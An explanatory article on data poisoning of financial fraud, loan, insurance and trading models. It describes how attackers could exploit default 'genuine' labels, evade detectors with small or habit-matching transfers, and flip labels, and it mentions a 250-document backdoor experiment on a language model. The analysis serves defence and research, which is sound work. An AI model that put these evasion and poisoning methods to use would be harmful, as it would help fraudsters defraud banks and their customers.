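# Protecting the training data of financial AI models against poisoning

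## How financial models are trained and how their data can be poisoned

Banks, insurers and lenders use statistical models to decide which card payments to block, which loan applications to approve and which insurance claims to review. A training program derives each model's rules from past records. Each record has a label, such as "fraud" or "genuine" for a payment, or "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan. Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, changing or mislabelling of these records so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Many institutions are exposed to this risk. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that about 92% of EU banks in a sample of 85 used AI in September 2025, mostly older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

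Outsiders such as customers, shops, claimants and brokers supply much of the training data. Some of them gain if the model learns the wrong thing, and they may not need to break into any system to make that happen. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, observes that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels.

### One card payment, from checkout to training set

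Suppose someone with stolen card details buys headphones for €180 from a web shop on 3 March. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes in detail what happens to the record of a purchase like this. They wrote the paper with the card processor Worldline and based their description on its working system.

At first, the record contains only a merchant number, a cardholder number, an amount, a date and a time. The card issuer's server checks the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active, all within milliseconds, and hand-written rules then block plainly fraudulent payments. The headphone purchase passes both checks. So far the buyer has chosen the amount, the time and the shop, and the shop's systems have supplied the rest. Shops that use *Custom fraud models*, a service of the payment company Stripe, add much more by attaching their own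 business data to each payment, and the model uses this data.

Software then calculates features, the numbers that the model works from. Typical ones are the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. Radar, Stripe's fraud product, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. Staff write the code that calculates the features, so an employee with the right access can distort a feature for every customer at once, either deliberately or by mistake. Customers also influence the features indirectly, because every purchase shifts the averages that the bank compares the next one with.

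The model scores each payment, and the highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators, who can check only a few alerts a day, phone the cardholders and record each payment as "genuine" or "fraudulent". They usually also go through the card's other recent payments, so one call can yield several labels. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains that newer systems can send the riskiest cases straight to the cardholder by text message. This produces labels faster, but no investigator reviews the case before the cardholder replies.

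The payment for the headphones gets a middling fraud score, and nobody phones the cardholder to check it. On 9 April the cardholder sees the charge on a statement and disputes it. The bank reverses the payment (a chargeback), and the record receives the label "fraud" five weeks late. If the cardholder had overlooked the charge, the record would have entered the training set as genuine. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe treats a payment as genuine by default if nobody disputes it within a waiting period of, say, a month. Because frauds are rare, nearly all the labels come from this default.

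This default is probably the weakest point in the pipeline. When a fraudster controls an account under a false name, there is no honest cardholder to dispute its payments, so they keep the "genuine" label. Genuine payments can also be labelled as fraud. Stripe's *Fraud detection software* warns of customers who dispute charges they had authorised. Merchants supply labels too. When a merchant refunds a payment and gives fraud as the reason, Stripe uses the report to improve its models and adds the card and email address to a block list, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*.

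The American analytics company FICO, whose product Falcon screens payments on 2.6 billion cards, applies a stricter test. In a book excerpt about Falcon, Siegel (2024) explains that FICO counts a disputed payment as fraud only if the cardholder has formally certified it. This prevents payments from being labelled as fraud in the training data on suspicion alone. But a fraud that nobody certifies isn't counted either, even if the bank has written off the money, and people are less likely to do the paperwork for small sums. Siegel finds this tolerable because small frauds cost little, but it is less tolerable if someone deliberately keeps the sums small.

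More than 9,000 banks send their card data to Falcon, about 20 billion records a month, and a bank must contribute data to use the model. One careless or dishonest bank could therefore affect a model that all the others rely on. The volume of data offers some protection because it lowers the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that an attacker controls. But the fraud examples are less protected, because FICO ends up with only about one million labelled frauds. A thousand false fraud labels would be a negligible share of 20 billion records, but 0.1% of the labelled frauds.

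After training, staff normally test the new model on held-back records and release it if it passes. The firm then repeats the process under a retraining policy, which sets how often it retrains and on which new data. Retraining can be very frequent. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the classifier is usually updated once a day, in the evening. Frequent updates help because both customers and fraudsters change their habits, but they leave little time to inspect the day's labels. Each model also affects its successor's training data, because its alerts determine which cards investigators check. Payments that Falcon blocks count as fraud in the next round of training unless the cardholder objects, which Siegel calls "almost a circular process". Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments, partly to measure its models' performance and partly to gather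 data for new ones.

### Who else can write to the data

A loan model depends on more distant suppliers, and its labels take longer to arrive because a lender needs months or years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Crisanto and colleagues list credit bureaus, public agencies, and vendors of market data and fraud indicators as outside sources. A bank's own payments, risk and compliance departments also supply data. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, identifies another source in the watchlists that firms use to check customers for money laundering. A lender that buys a credit bureau's file seldom sees the evidence behind the entries, so it inherits any bad data the bureau accepted.

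People with access to the files themselves can also poison the data. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) singles out trusted insiders, who have more direct access to AI systems than outsiders do. Intruders can gain the same access by breaking in, which is becoming easier. The BIS's *When machines attack* (2026) lists a higher likelihood of breach among the risks that the newest AI models pose to financial firms.

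An insider or intruder can in principle change any record, including old ones with settled labels. A customer can add only new records, one at a time, and has to pay for each purchase or fill in each form. File access controls stop the intruder, but they don't prevent a customer from adding poisoned records this way.

### What the attacker wants

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse across a wide range of cases. A saboteur or an extortionist might want that, but a fraudster mostly would not, since a fraud model that fails everywhere soon attracts attention. A fraudster would rather use a targeted attack, which produces errors on chosen cases, such as the payments of one shop or the applications from one broker, and leaves the model's other results unchanged. A backdoor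 is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase in a document. The attacker must both poison the training data and later present the trigger, and the model passes ordinary tests until the trigger is presented.

Each aim is open to several methods. Zeng and colleagues distinguish changed labels, changed features and whole records slipped into the training set.

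Poisoning differs from evasion, which means deceiving a finished model while it is in use. A thief who keeps a purchase small so that it looks like the cardholder's usual shopping evades the model without changing it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack, according to an OECD summary. The Treasury's definition of poisoning is broader than the one used here because it also includes direct tampering with a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

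The damage from an evasion ends with the payment that got through, while poisoning does damage until somebody finds the bad records, removes them and retrains the model. In finance, though, an evasion can also corrupt the training data. If a thief's purchase of headphones gets past the model and nobody disputes the charge, it becomes a training record mislabelled as legitimate, even if the thief never meant to affect the next model.

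### Recall and false positives

Nearly every experiment on fraud models measures recall, the share of frauds the model catches, and false positives, the legitimate payments or customers it flags.

Stripe puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000, so a million payments would include 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate payments. If a model catches 800 of the frauds, its recall is 80%. Stripe also reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and at that rate the model would produce 999 false positives. More than half of the 1,799 payments it stops would therefore be legitimate. Legitimate payments so outnumber frauds that even a tiny error rate can produce more false positives than frauds caught, so a bank cannot simply make its model stricter whenever it suspects poisoning.

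In the same example, a targeted attack would barely change the model's average performance. If an attacker trains the model to pass ten of the 1,000 frauds that it would otherwise have caught, true recall falls from 80% to 79%. The bank can count only the frauds it knows about, so if nobody disputes those ten, it records 790 caught out of 990, or 79.8%. A drop that small would rarely prompt an investigation.

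### The questions that defences answer

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministries and central banks of seven large economies, puts its guidance to financial firms as questions, among them "Are data sources vetted and is lineage tracked?" Defences against poisoning can be sorted in the same way, by what each of them asks:

- Has the data changed? An integrity check tests whether a file is the same as at a known earlier moment, usually by means of a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) or a digital signature.
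- Where did it come from? Data lineage is the record of where data originated, what was done to it and which models used it.
- Does it look right? A purification filter removes or repairs suspect records before or during training.
- Who may alter it? Firms classify data by sensitivity and limit who can read or write each class.
- Does the model still behave? Staff monitor its results over time and test it on a trusted set, a small body of data that they have checked by hand and keep apart.

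If the cardholder never complained, most of the checks on this list are unlikely to flag the headphones purchase. The integrity check passes because nobody touched the record after the bank stored it. Lineage leads back to a real shop and a real card. The record looks statistically ordinary, so a filter is unlikely to remove it. Everyone who wrote to it had the right to do so. Only the last question has much chance of exposing the fraud, and then only if there are many such records or the trusted set happens to contain frauds of the same kind. Monitoring is also harder because of drift, the change over time in the data a model sees or in how that data relates to the outcome. A slow poisoning and a genuine change in shopping habits can look much alike on a chart.

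### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, no bank, insurer, regulator or court appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned the training data of a financial model. In late 2023, the Treasury held 42 in-depth interviews with financial firms, their suppliers and other industry bodies. Most of the financial firms' representatives said the successful attacks so far had mainly involved social engineering (tricking people) and identity spoofing, but they thought some attackers may have experimented with attacks on AI systems.

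The nearest thing to a financial case of poisoning is the synthetic identity, a fake person whom fraudsters assemble from the details of several real ones. They make the fake person behave like a normal customer to build up a credit profile, then take out large loans and disappear. The Treasury cites an estimate by the Auriemma Group that this cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, a fifth of their credit losses. False records enter credit files this way, and lenders may well train on them. But the fraudsters' aim is to get the loans, and any damage to training data is a side effect, so this is not poisoning by the definition above.

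There is slightly more evidence of poisoning outside finance. Goldblum and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, and research showing that an attacker could corrupt the email filter SpamBayes through its training messages. *Anthropic*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, reports a finding from Microsoft's security team that attackers have used badly configured cloud storage to alter or insert AI training data. This second-hand account names no bank, but banks keep data in the same kind of storage.

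Nearly all the other evidence comes from laboratory work. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites as its main evidence an experiment in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Such experiments show what is possible under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how often anyone attempts it. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real financial conditions.

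In a 2020 survey that Goldblum and colleagues cite, organisations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. Crisanto and colleagues, however, call attacks during the training and development of generative models "complex and less likely" than attacks after release. That judgement seems reasonable for a large language model that a technology company trains privately, but it applies poorly to a fraud model that learns every evening from which transactions customers did and did not dispute.

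It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of recorded poisoning attacks should be. The FSB (Financial Stability Board), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, finds AI-related cyber risks and problems of model governance particularly hard to monitor, partly because little data is available. A bank that finds a batch of frauds labelled as genuine will also struggle to tell whether someone poisoned the data, because the same wrong labels appear when cardholders don't read their statements and so never report the fraud.

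## A bank fraud detector that retrains on its own decisions

If the cardholder had overlooked the headphones purchase, the bank would have recorded it as genuine by accident. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who creates such false records on purpose. The thief controls the online banking of thirty customers and sends transfers from their accounts. When the bank's fraud detector lets one of these transfers through, the bank stores it as legitimate, and at the next retraining the detector learns from it as an example of normal behaviour. The thief can then try a larger sum.

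The thief does not access the bank's database and has no control over the labels, because the bank's own system assigns them. The researchers, at the Politecnico di Milano, knew of no earlier study of poisoning in fraud detection.

### The bank's data and its six detectors

The transfers come from an Italian bank. The older set has 583,920 transfers from December 2012 to September 2013, and the newer set has 470,950 from October 2014 to February 2015. Experts had inspected both sets by hand, and both contain only legitimate transfers. The researchers also had a file of 627 transfers that included real frauds, but it was too small to train on. They generated the remaining frauds with a procedure that banking experts had validated, until frauds made up 0.73% of the older set and 1.02% of the newer one.

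The newer set serves as the bank's data. The thief trains a substitute detector on the older set and tests transfers on that detector before sending them. Both sets come from the same bank, so even a thief who is meant to know nothing about the target trains on that bank's own records. Paladini and colleagues list this as a limitation. It probably makes their thief more successful than a real one would be.

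They attacked six detectors. Logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM) both add up weighted features. Random forest and XGBoost combine many small decision trees. The other two were a small neural network and a system they call "active learning", which pairs the random forest with an autoencoder, a network used to find unusual records without labels.

Before the attack, all six detectors caught more than 90% of fraudulent transfers, but they also flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate ones, compared with Stripe's 0.1%. Roughly four in five of their alerts, or more, were false. Detectors that flag so many transfers should be hard to fool, so a bank whose detector flags fewer might do worse than these results suggest.

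### How an accepted fraud becomes a training record

The attack runs in rounds. Malware lets the thief see a victim's past transfers, and the thief drafts new ones whose amounts and times suit the victim's habits. The thief then screens the drafts with the substitute detector, which rejected about nine in ten when the thief had limited knowledge of the bank. The bank's real detector then accepted between 49% and 83% of the transfers the thief sent. If the real detector flags a transfer, the bank freezes the account and the thief loses that victim. After the bank retrains its detector, the thief starts another round with higher amounts.

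The simulation assumes that no victim reports a fraud during its two months, so every accepted fraud keeps its "legitimate" label. This assumption strongly favors the thief. In the costliest case, the thief took an average of €34,000 from each victim. Some victims would surely have noticed and complained, and the bank would then have corrected the labels and blocked the thief from their accounts. The results are easier to believe for small thefts spread over time, which victims are more likely to miss.

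### What the thief stole

The researchers varied how much the thief knew. In their worst case, which they consider hardly achievable in practice, the thief knows the detector's features, algorithm, settings, training data and retraining schedule. The thief can then build an exact copy and send only transfers that the copy accepts, so the bank's detector flags none of them. Losses in this case ranged from €213,026 to €1,029,231 over two months.

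They also tested a thief who knows the features and the schedule but not the algorithm or the training data, and one who knows nothing about the detector. Both can see some of the victims' past transfers. Against these two, the detectors eventually flagged a fraud on 53% to 91% of the victims' accounts (the paper's introduction gives 55% to 91%). Average losses still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, because the flag often came late. The median time to detection was between 2.6 and 16 days, depending on the detector and on how quickly the thief raised the amounts. Thieves who raised them quickly tended to take more in total than patient ones, despite the higher risk.

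The bank's losses depended heavily on its choice of detector. A greedy thief with no knowledge took €65,107 when the bank used a random forest and €349,876 when it used the SVM. Knowing the features and the schedule did not consistently help the thief, since only the random forest lost more in every setting. Full knowledge helped a great deal, raising the random forest's losses to between 4.7 and 6.3 times those caused by a thief with no knowledge. For a bank, this suggests that guarding the trained model and its training data matters more than hiding the list of features.

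### Weekly and two-weekly retraining

The simulated bank retrained its detector either every week or every two weeks. It weighted recent transfers more heavily, so a six-month-old transfer counted about 37% as much as a new one. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two schedules, and their tables show only the two-week results. They report one large exception in the text. When a thief with full knowledge attacked the neural network, losses were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks.

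The retraining policy may still matter, since one week and two weeks are similar intervals. The researchers ran no simulation in which the bank left its detector unchanged, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from poisoned training data. When the thief had limited knowledge, the sums stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. But the thief was deliberately raising the amounts, and an unchanged detector might also have accepted many of the larger transfers.

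Each fraud the bank accepts also helps the thief even without retraining, because it immediately changes the customer's history, such as the total sent in the past 7 or 14 days. A €2,000 transfer looks odd for someone who usually sends €300, but less odd after the bank has accepted transfers of €900 and €1,400 from the same account.

Doubling the number of retrainings did not noticeably help the thief against most of the detectors, as it should have if retraining itself caused most of the damage. This indirect evidence suggests that the customer's altered history may have mattered more than the altered model. Even the neural network's result is hard to interpret, because the thief moves to higher amounts after each retraining, and a weekly schedule gives more opportunities to do so.

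A bank could also keep its retraining schedule but delay the use of new records, as in the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe. In a two-month attack, a one-month delay would keep the first month's frauds out of training until the second month, giving victims time to report them. But the detector would adapt more slowly to new habits, and the delay would protect the history features only if the bank applied it to them too. Paladini and colleagues did not test this option.

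### Why outlier filters missed the false records

An obvious precaution is to remove unusual records before training. Paladini and colleagues tested a filter that learns from trusted records what normal transfers look like and discards new records that differ too much from them. They built one version with an autoencoder and another that measures the distance to similar records. Against thieves with limited knowledge, average losses ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher than without a filter. They attribute this variation to the random choice of victims and conclude that the filters brought no consistent benefit.

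The filters failed because the false records are inliers. The thief picks amounts and times that fit the victim, and sends only transfers that a detector has already judged ordinary. A filter strict enough to catch them would throw out many honest transfers too. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports the same weakness in filters that trim suspect records from the training data of models that predict a number.

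The swings also show how noisy the experiment is. The researchers ran each simulation only three times, with thirty victims each time. If the random choice of victims can move the average loss by 30% or 40%, a defence has to cut losses by considerably more than that before anyone can be confident that it works.

### Training on artificial frauds

The defence that Paladini and colleagues propose tries to show the detector the thief's transfers before the thief sends any. The bank repeats four steps at every retraining:

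1. It trains the detector in the usual way, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. It picks real transfers at random from the period since the last training and turns each one into an artificial fraud. The amount and the time stay the same, since a careful thief would imitate them. The recipient's account, the internet connection and similar details change.
3. It runs the artificial frauds through the detector and keeps only those that the detector wrongly accepts.
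4. It puts these into the training data in place of the originals, with the correct label, "fraud", and trains the detector again.

In the paper's example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account on 24 October 2014 and confirms the transfer by text message. The artificial fraud has the same customer, amount and time, but it goes to a Spanish account, uses a different internet provider and has no text message confirmation. The detector learns from many such pairs to rely less on amounts and times and more on details a thief cannot easily copy, such as the destination account, which has to be one the thief controls.

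The table shows the money stolen from thirty victims over two months, in thousands of euros, with the detector retrained every two weeks. The ranges cover patient and greedy thieves. "Limited knowledge" covers both thieves who know the detector's features and thieves who know nothing about it.

| Detector | Limited knowledge, no defence | Limited knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, with defence |
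|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 47–63 | 18–61 | 213–328 | 170–241 |
| Logistic regression | 188–388 | 29–124 | 362–871 | 231–361 |
| Neural network | 218–310 | 22–164 | 461–555 | 227–378 |
| Random forest | 42–105 | 0–30 | 265–347 | 65–127 |
| SVM | 187–350 | 1–96 | 836–1,029 | 162–308 |
| XGBoost | 117–265 | 0–3 | 363–468 | 76–146 |

When the thief had limited knowledge, the defence reduced the amount stolen in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and knowledge, by between 12.84% and 100%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives a range of 31.89% to 95.55% for the cases in which the defence did not stop the attack completely. The table of results shows 31.89% as an increase in theft, from €46,622 to €61,491, when a patient thief with no knowledge attacked the active learning system. A thief with full knowledge still escaped detection, but took between 18.12% and 84.26%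 less because fewer fraudulent transfers could get past the detector.

The defence helped the active learning system least. Averaged over the three strategies, the system's losses to a thief with no knowledge fell by only 6%, well within the noise. With weekly retraining, the defence sometimes increased its losses, by up to 38.70%. The system was already one of the two hardest detectors to get past, so the defence had less room to help. Another possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the system's autoencoder does not use labels and so cannot learn from correctly labelled frauds.

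The defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. The researchers had ruled out in advance any setting that more than doubled them. If a detector wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate transfers without the defence, it would wrongly flag between about 5,670 and 9,140 with it. Customers and investigators would have to deal with the extra false alarms every day, even when no one was attacking the bank.

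The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. If the detector rejects that transfer, the thief loses the account and no false record reaches the training set. The defence is much weaker once a fraud has got through and the detector has learned from the false record. In one test of the SVM, the stolen sums then grew by an average of 256% a week with the defence and 83% without it, although the defence still cut the total loss by 68%. In effect, it is a defence against evasion that also prevents poisoning as a by-product. It requires clean training data at the start.

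The bank also has to guess correctly how thieves will behave. The artificial frauds imitate a thief who logs in from another device with stolen credentials. Some thieves instead hijack a transfer that the victim is making, so the connection details look normal. The recipient's account is still different, but there are fewer signs of fraud to detect. Paladini and colleagues also tried a standard form of adversarial training from image recognition, which adds small calculated changes to the inputs. It did little to reduce the neural network's losses, which rose by 13% against a thief with no knowledge and fell by 4% to 6% against the others.

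### Does transaction volume protect a bank?

In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to affect training, because production systems handle so many every day. They consider evasion a more serious threat. One of them works at the card processor Worldline and so knows the volumes involved. Their paper does not discuss the one by Paladini and colleagues, which appeared two months later.

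If poisoning is impractical and a bank's ordinary checks against evasion are good enough, the extra false positives from the defence described above are a waste. Lunghi and colleagues themselves warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will raise needless alarms or miss ordinary frauds.

In the Milan simulation, a thief with limited knowledge added about 55 to 114 false records to a data set of some 476,000, a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 0.02%. A thief with full knowledge added about 99 to 203. These counts don't refute the volume objection, because they show that a thief can steal a lot of money with a hundred transfers, not that a hundred records changed the model.

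There is some reason to doubt that they did. None of the detectors' features identifies the customer, so retraining cannot make a detector more lenient toward thirty particular people. It can only make the detector treat transfers of a certain pattern as normal for everybody, and all the other records of that pattern also influence the result. The volume objection is therefore strong here, but it is wrong to compare the false records with the total number of transfers. The data set holds only about 4,900 frauds, and a hundred false records could matter if they lie close to a small group of those.

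Millions of transfers by other people do not dilute the false records in a customer's own history. The average customer in the newer data set made about eight transfers in five months. The thief added roughly two to four per victim with limited knowledge, and up to seven with full knowledge. If the victims were typical customers, false records made up between a fifth and a third of their history in the limited-knowledge cases. To protect this history, a bank could leave unconfirmed transfers to new recipients out of the averages for a few weeks, although Paladini and colleagues did not try this.

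Lunghi and colleagues also concede that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, which would make poisoning easier. The effect was modest in the Milan simulation, where the newest transfers counted a little more than twice as much as the oldest. A system that retrains every night and quickly drops old data would be more vulnerable to poisoning.

Volume does seem to protect against untargeted damage. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed frauds into training data that a detector treated as legitimate. On the XBlock data set, the detector caught 80.5% of one kind of disguised fraud when the training data was clean, 85.6% when frauds made up 0.8% of it, 68.2% at 5%, and 39.0% at 10%. On a second data set, from Reddit, even 10% did no clear harm. Neither set contains bank records, and the researchers added ordinary frauds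 instead of records crafted to do damage, so a clever attacker might need fewer. Still, Falcon receives 20 billion records each month, so an attacker would need a billion false ones to make up 5% of a month's data.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) raise a separate objection in *FRAUD-RLA*. Earlier attacks of this type require installing malware on each victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card and limits how many attacks a criminal can carry out. Many card systems also use the history of the payment terminal, so the thief would have to control that too. Paladini and colleagues assume the same kind of access to victims' transfers, but their thief needs only thirty victims and took almost €13,000 from each in the most profitable case where the thief had limited knowledge. The need for malware makes mass attacks on cards unlikely, but it is less of an obstacle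 to a gang targeting a few dozen well-filled bank accounts.

Delayed checks are a bigger problem for the thief. As Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023, a payment that passes the automatic check can still get the card blocked when investigators review it later. The Milan simulation leaves out both these later corrections and complaints from victims. The attack's success against a real bank would therefore depend more on how soon the bank corrects wrong labels than on transaction volume.

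### Later tests of defences

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against evasion, not poisoning, on four public data sets: two of card and online payments, one of simulated card payments and one of loans from Lending Club, an American lender. The results are still relevant because the Milan defence works by stopping evasion.

The scores here show how well a neural network ranked bad records above good ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the loan data, the network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under attack. Training on attack examples brought the score back to 0.316. The same method raised the scores under attack from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. It did not help on the remaining card data, where results varied widely from run to run.

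Zeng and colleagues also tested a simple rule that cuts extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. It made no difference on the loan data and lowered the score on the other three datasets. Like the filters in Milan, the rule changes only values that stand out.

Adversarial training did well in this benchmark and badly in Milan, probably because of how closely the training examples matched the attack. In *FraudBench*, the researchers trained the network on examples from the same attack method, at the same strength, that they later used to test it. In Milan, the standard method failed because its examples looked nothing like the thief's transfers. The artificial frauds succeeded because the researchers had designed them with that thief in mind. Neither study shows how well such training works when attackers change their methods in response, and Paladini and colleagues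 leave this question for future work.

In the benchmark, the number of successful attacks also depended on which fields the simulated attacker could change. On the online payments data, an average of 94 attacks succeeded when the attacker could change any field, as long as the record remained valid. That fell to about four when the attacker could change only the fields a customer controls. On the loan data, the same restriction gave no protection, and successful attacks rose from 2,071 to 2,832. The loan model relied heavily on details that borrowers supply themselves, such as income, loan purpose and loan amount.

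## Flipped labels in insurance claims and trading data

Someone who can edit labels directly, such as a claims handler or an intruder in the claims database, can change "fraud" to "honest", or the reverse, and leave the rest of the record alone. Researchers call this label flipping. It is easier than the attack in the Milan simulation, in which the thief did not change any labels.

### An insurance fraud model that lost nearly half its recall

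In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in a set of one million insurance claims. They trained one random forest on the clean data and another on the flipped data. Accuracy, the share of claims that the model classifies correctly, fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Recall, the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, fell from 88% to 47%, and the share of honest claims wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, fell from 79% to 38%.

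Kure and colleagues say they flipped 5% of "fraud and non-fraud labels" when they describe their method, but they mention only fraud labels when they describe their data. If 3% of the claims were fraudulent, the first description would mean 50,000 changed labels and the second 1,500.

They don't say where the claims came from or how many were fraudulent, and their results imply conflicting shares of fraud. A recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 2.8% give an accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of the test claims are fraudulent. The precision of 38% fits a share of about 3.5%, which would put the accuracy at about 95%. The clean model's figures conflict in the same way. Either some of the numbers are wrong or they come from different test data.

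The paper also omits the number of repeated runs, though it mentions them and gives margins of error. Its abstract says defences restored accuracy by 15–20% on average, but the results include no test of a defence. The researchers describe flipping labels before splitting the claims into training and test sets, so some test labels may be wrong too.

Accuracy fell much more gently in other experiments. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels on small pictures of digits and clothing. Their random forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost up to 7. They ran each test once. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy declined almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels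 were wrong. A sudden collapse with only 5% of labels flipped would be unusual, although the pictures were split evenly among ten classes and fraud data is far more lopsided.

### What 5% does to a rare class

Flipping labels at random can corrupt a rare class far more than a common one. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent, and someone flips 5% of the labels at random. This relabels 485 honest claims as "fraud" and 15 fraudulent claims as "honest". Of the 770 claims now labelled "fraud", 485 (63%) are mislabelled, compared with only 15 of the 9,230 labelled "honest" (0.16%).

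A model can still learn something from data in which 5% of the labels have been flipped at random. If a share *p* of some type of claim is fraudulent, the flipping changes the share labelled "fraud" to 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.9*p*. A type with 80% fraud now appears to have 77%, and a type with 1% appears to have 5.9%. The riskier type still looks riskier, so a model with plenty of examples of each can rank them correctly. The model is less reliable on types with only a handful of examples, where wrong labels can outnumber the right ones.

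Flipped test labels could also distort the insurance result. In the same example, an undamaged model that catches 88% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest claims would appear to have a recall of 33% when measured against the 770 "fraud" labels. Its precision would hardly change, however, so wrong test labels cannot explain the whole decline that Kure and colleagues report.

Random flipping is also easy to notice, because the share of claims labelled "fraud" rises from 3% to 7.7%. An attacker who wants particular claims paid would flip only fraud labels. Flipping 15 of them reduces the count from 300 to 285, which looks like ordinary variation. If all 15 claims involve the same repair garage, the training data may have no examples of that garage's scheme still labelled as fraud.

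### Flipping the costliest trades

In a trading model, the label is the trade that would have made money. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on daily prices of Google shares from 2006 to 2014. The network used 30 days of price changes to decide whether to buy or sell, and was meant to predict the price two weeks later.

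The researchers simulated the clean model's trades on every 30-day window in the training data. They then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels in the least profitable 10% of windows and trained a new model. In a simulation on later prices, the clean model earned $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915.

The profit fell by $3,663, which is 133% of the clean model's profit. Zeng and colleagues, in their survey of financial AI, describe this as an increase in losses of more than 130%, but the clean model made a profit, so it had no losses to increase.

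Accuracy fell only slightly. Gallagher and colleagues suggest this is because every prediction counts equally toward accuracy, while profit depends heavily on a few large gains and losses. A firm that monitored only accuracy could easily miss the attack.

The evidence is thin, though, since it covers one share and one network, with a single profit figure for each version. Chance may also have played a large part. The clean network's prediction error was 4.95 in one part of the study and 2.65 in another, which the researchers attributed to retraining from new random starting values. Poisoning raised the error from 2.65 to 5.8, and that increase is not much larger than the difference between the two clean versions.

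The attacker needs access to the training data and a working copy of the model, which Gallagher and colleagues suggest could come through a malicious employee or a network breach. A trading firm can easily check for flipped labels by recomputing every label from published prices and comparing the results with its training data. An insurer can't do this, because a fraud label depends on an investigator's judgement.

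The two experiments are not enough to support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that low-effort random flipping can do damage comparable to careful targeting. The experiments used different models trained on different data, and one set of results is internally inconsistent.

### Flipping labels to get one loan approved

A loan applicant may want to change only one decision. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, estimated how many labels an attacker would have to flip to do this in linear models such as logistic regression. The exact minimum is impractical to compute for large data sets, so they calculated lower and upper limits.

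On a public loan data set with 11,200 training records, the lower and upper limits averaged 111 and 3,548 flips, or about 1% and 32% of the labels. On census records, the upper limit averaged only about 3%. The upper limit counts every label the altered model disagrees with, including those an unaltered model would also get wrong. The high figure for loans may therefore mean that a linear model fits the data badly, so it does not prove safety.

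### Comparing each claim with its neighbours

One automatic check compares each claim's label with those of the claims closest to it in amount, timing, claimant history and other features, on the assumption that similar claims should have the same label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a version that flags a record if most of its ten nearest neighbours have a different label.

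In the example of 10,000 claims, this check should find most of the 485 false frauds, because honest claims surround them. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) found that neighbour checks did relatively better on data with unequal classes, probably for this reason. But the check will miss many of the 15 hidden frauds, because if a hidden fraud resembles honest claims, its false label matches its neighbours' labels.

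The check can also do harm. Suppose investigators have found five cases of a new kind of fraud, all very similar to each other but unlike any older fraud. Each case's ten nearest neighbours include at most four frauds, which are the other new cases, and at least six honest claims, so the check flags all five correct labels as errors. If the insurer deletes whatever the check flags, the next model will have no examples of the new fraud to learn from.

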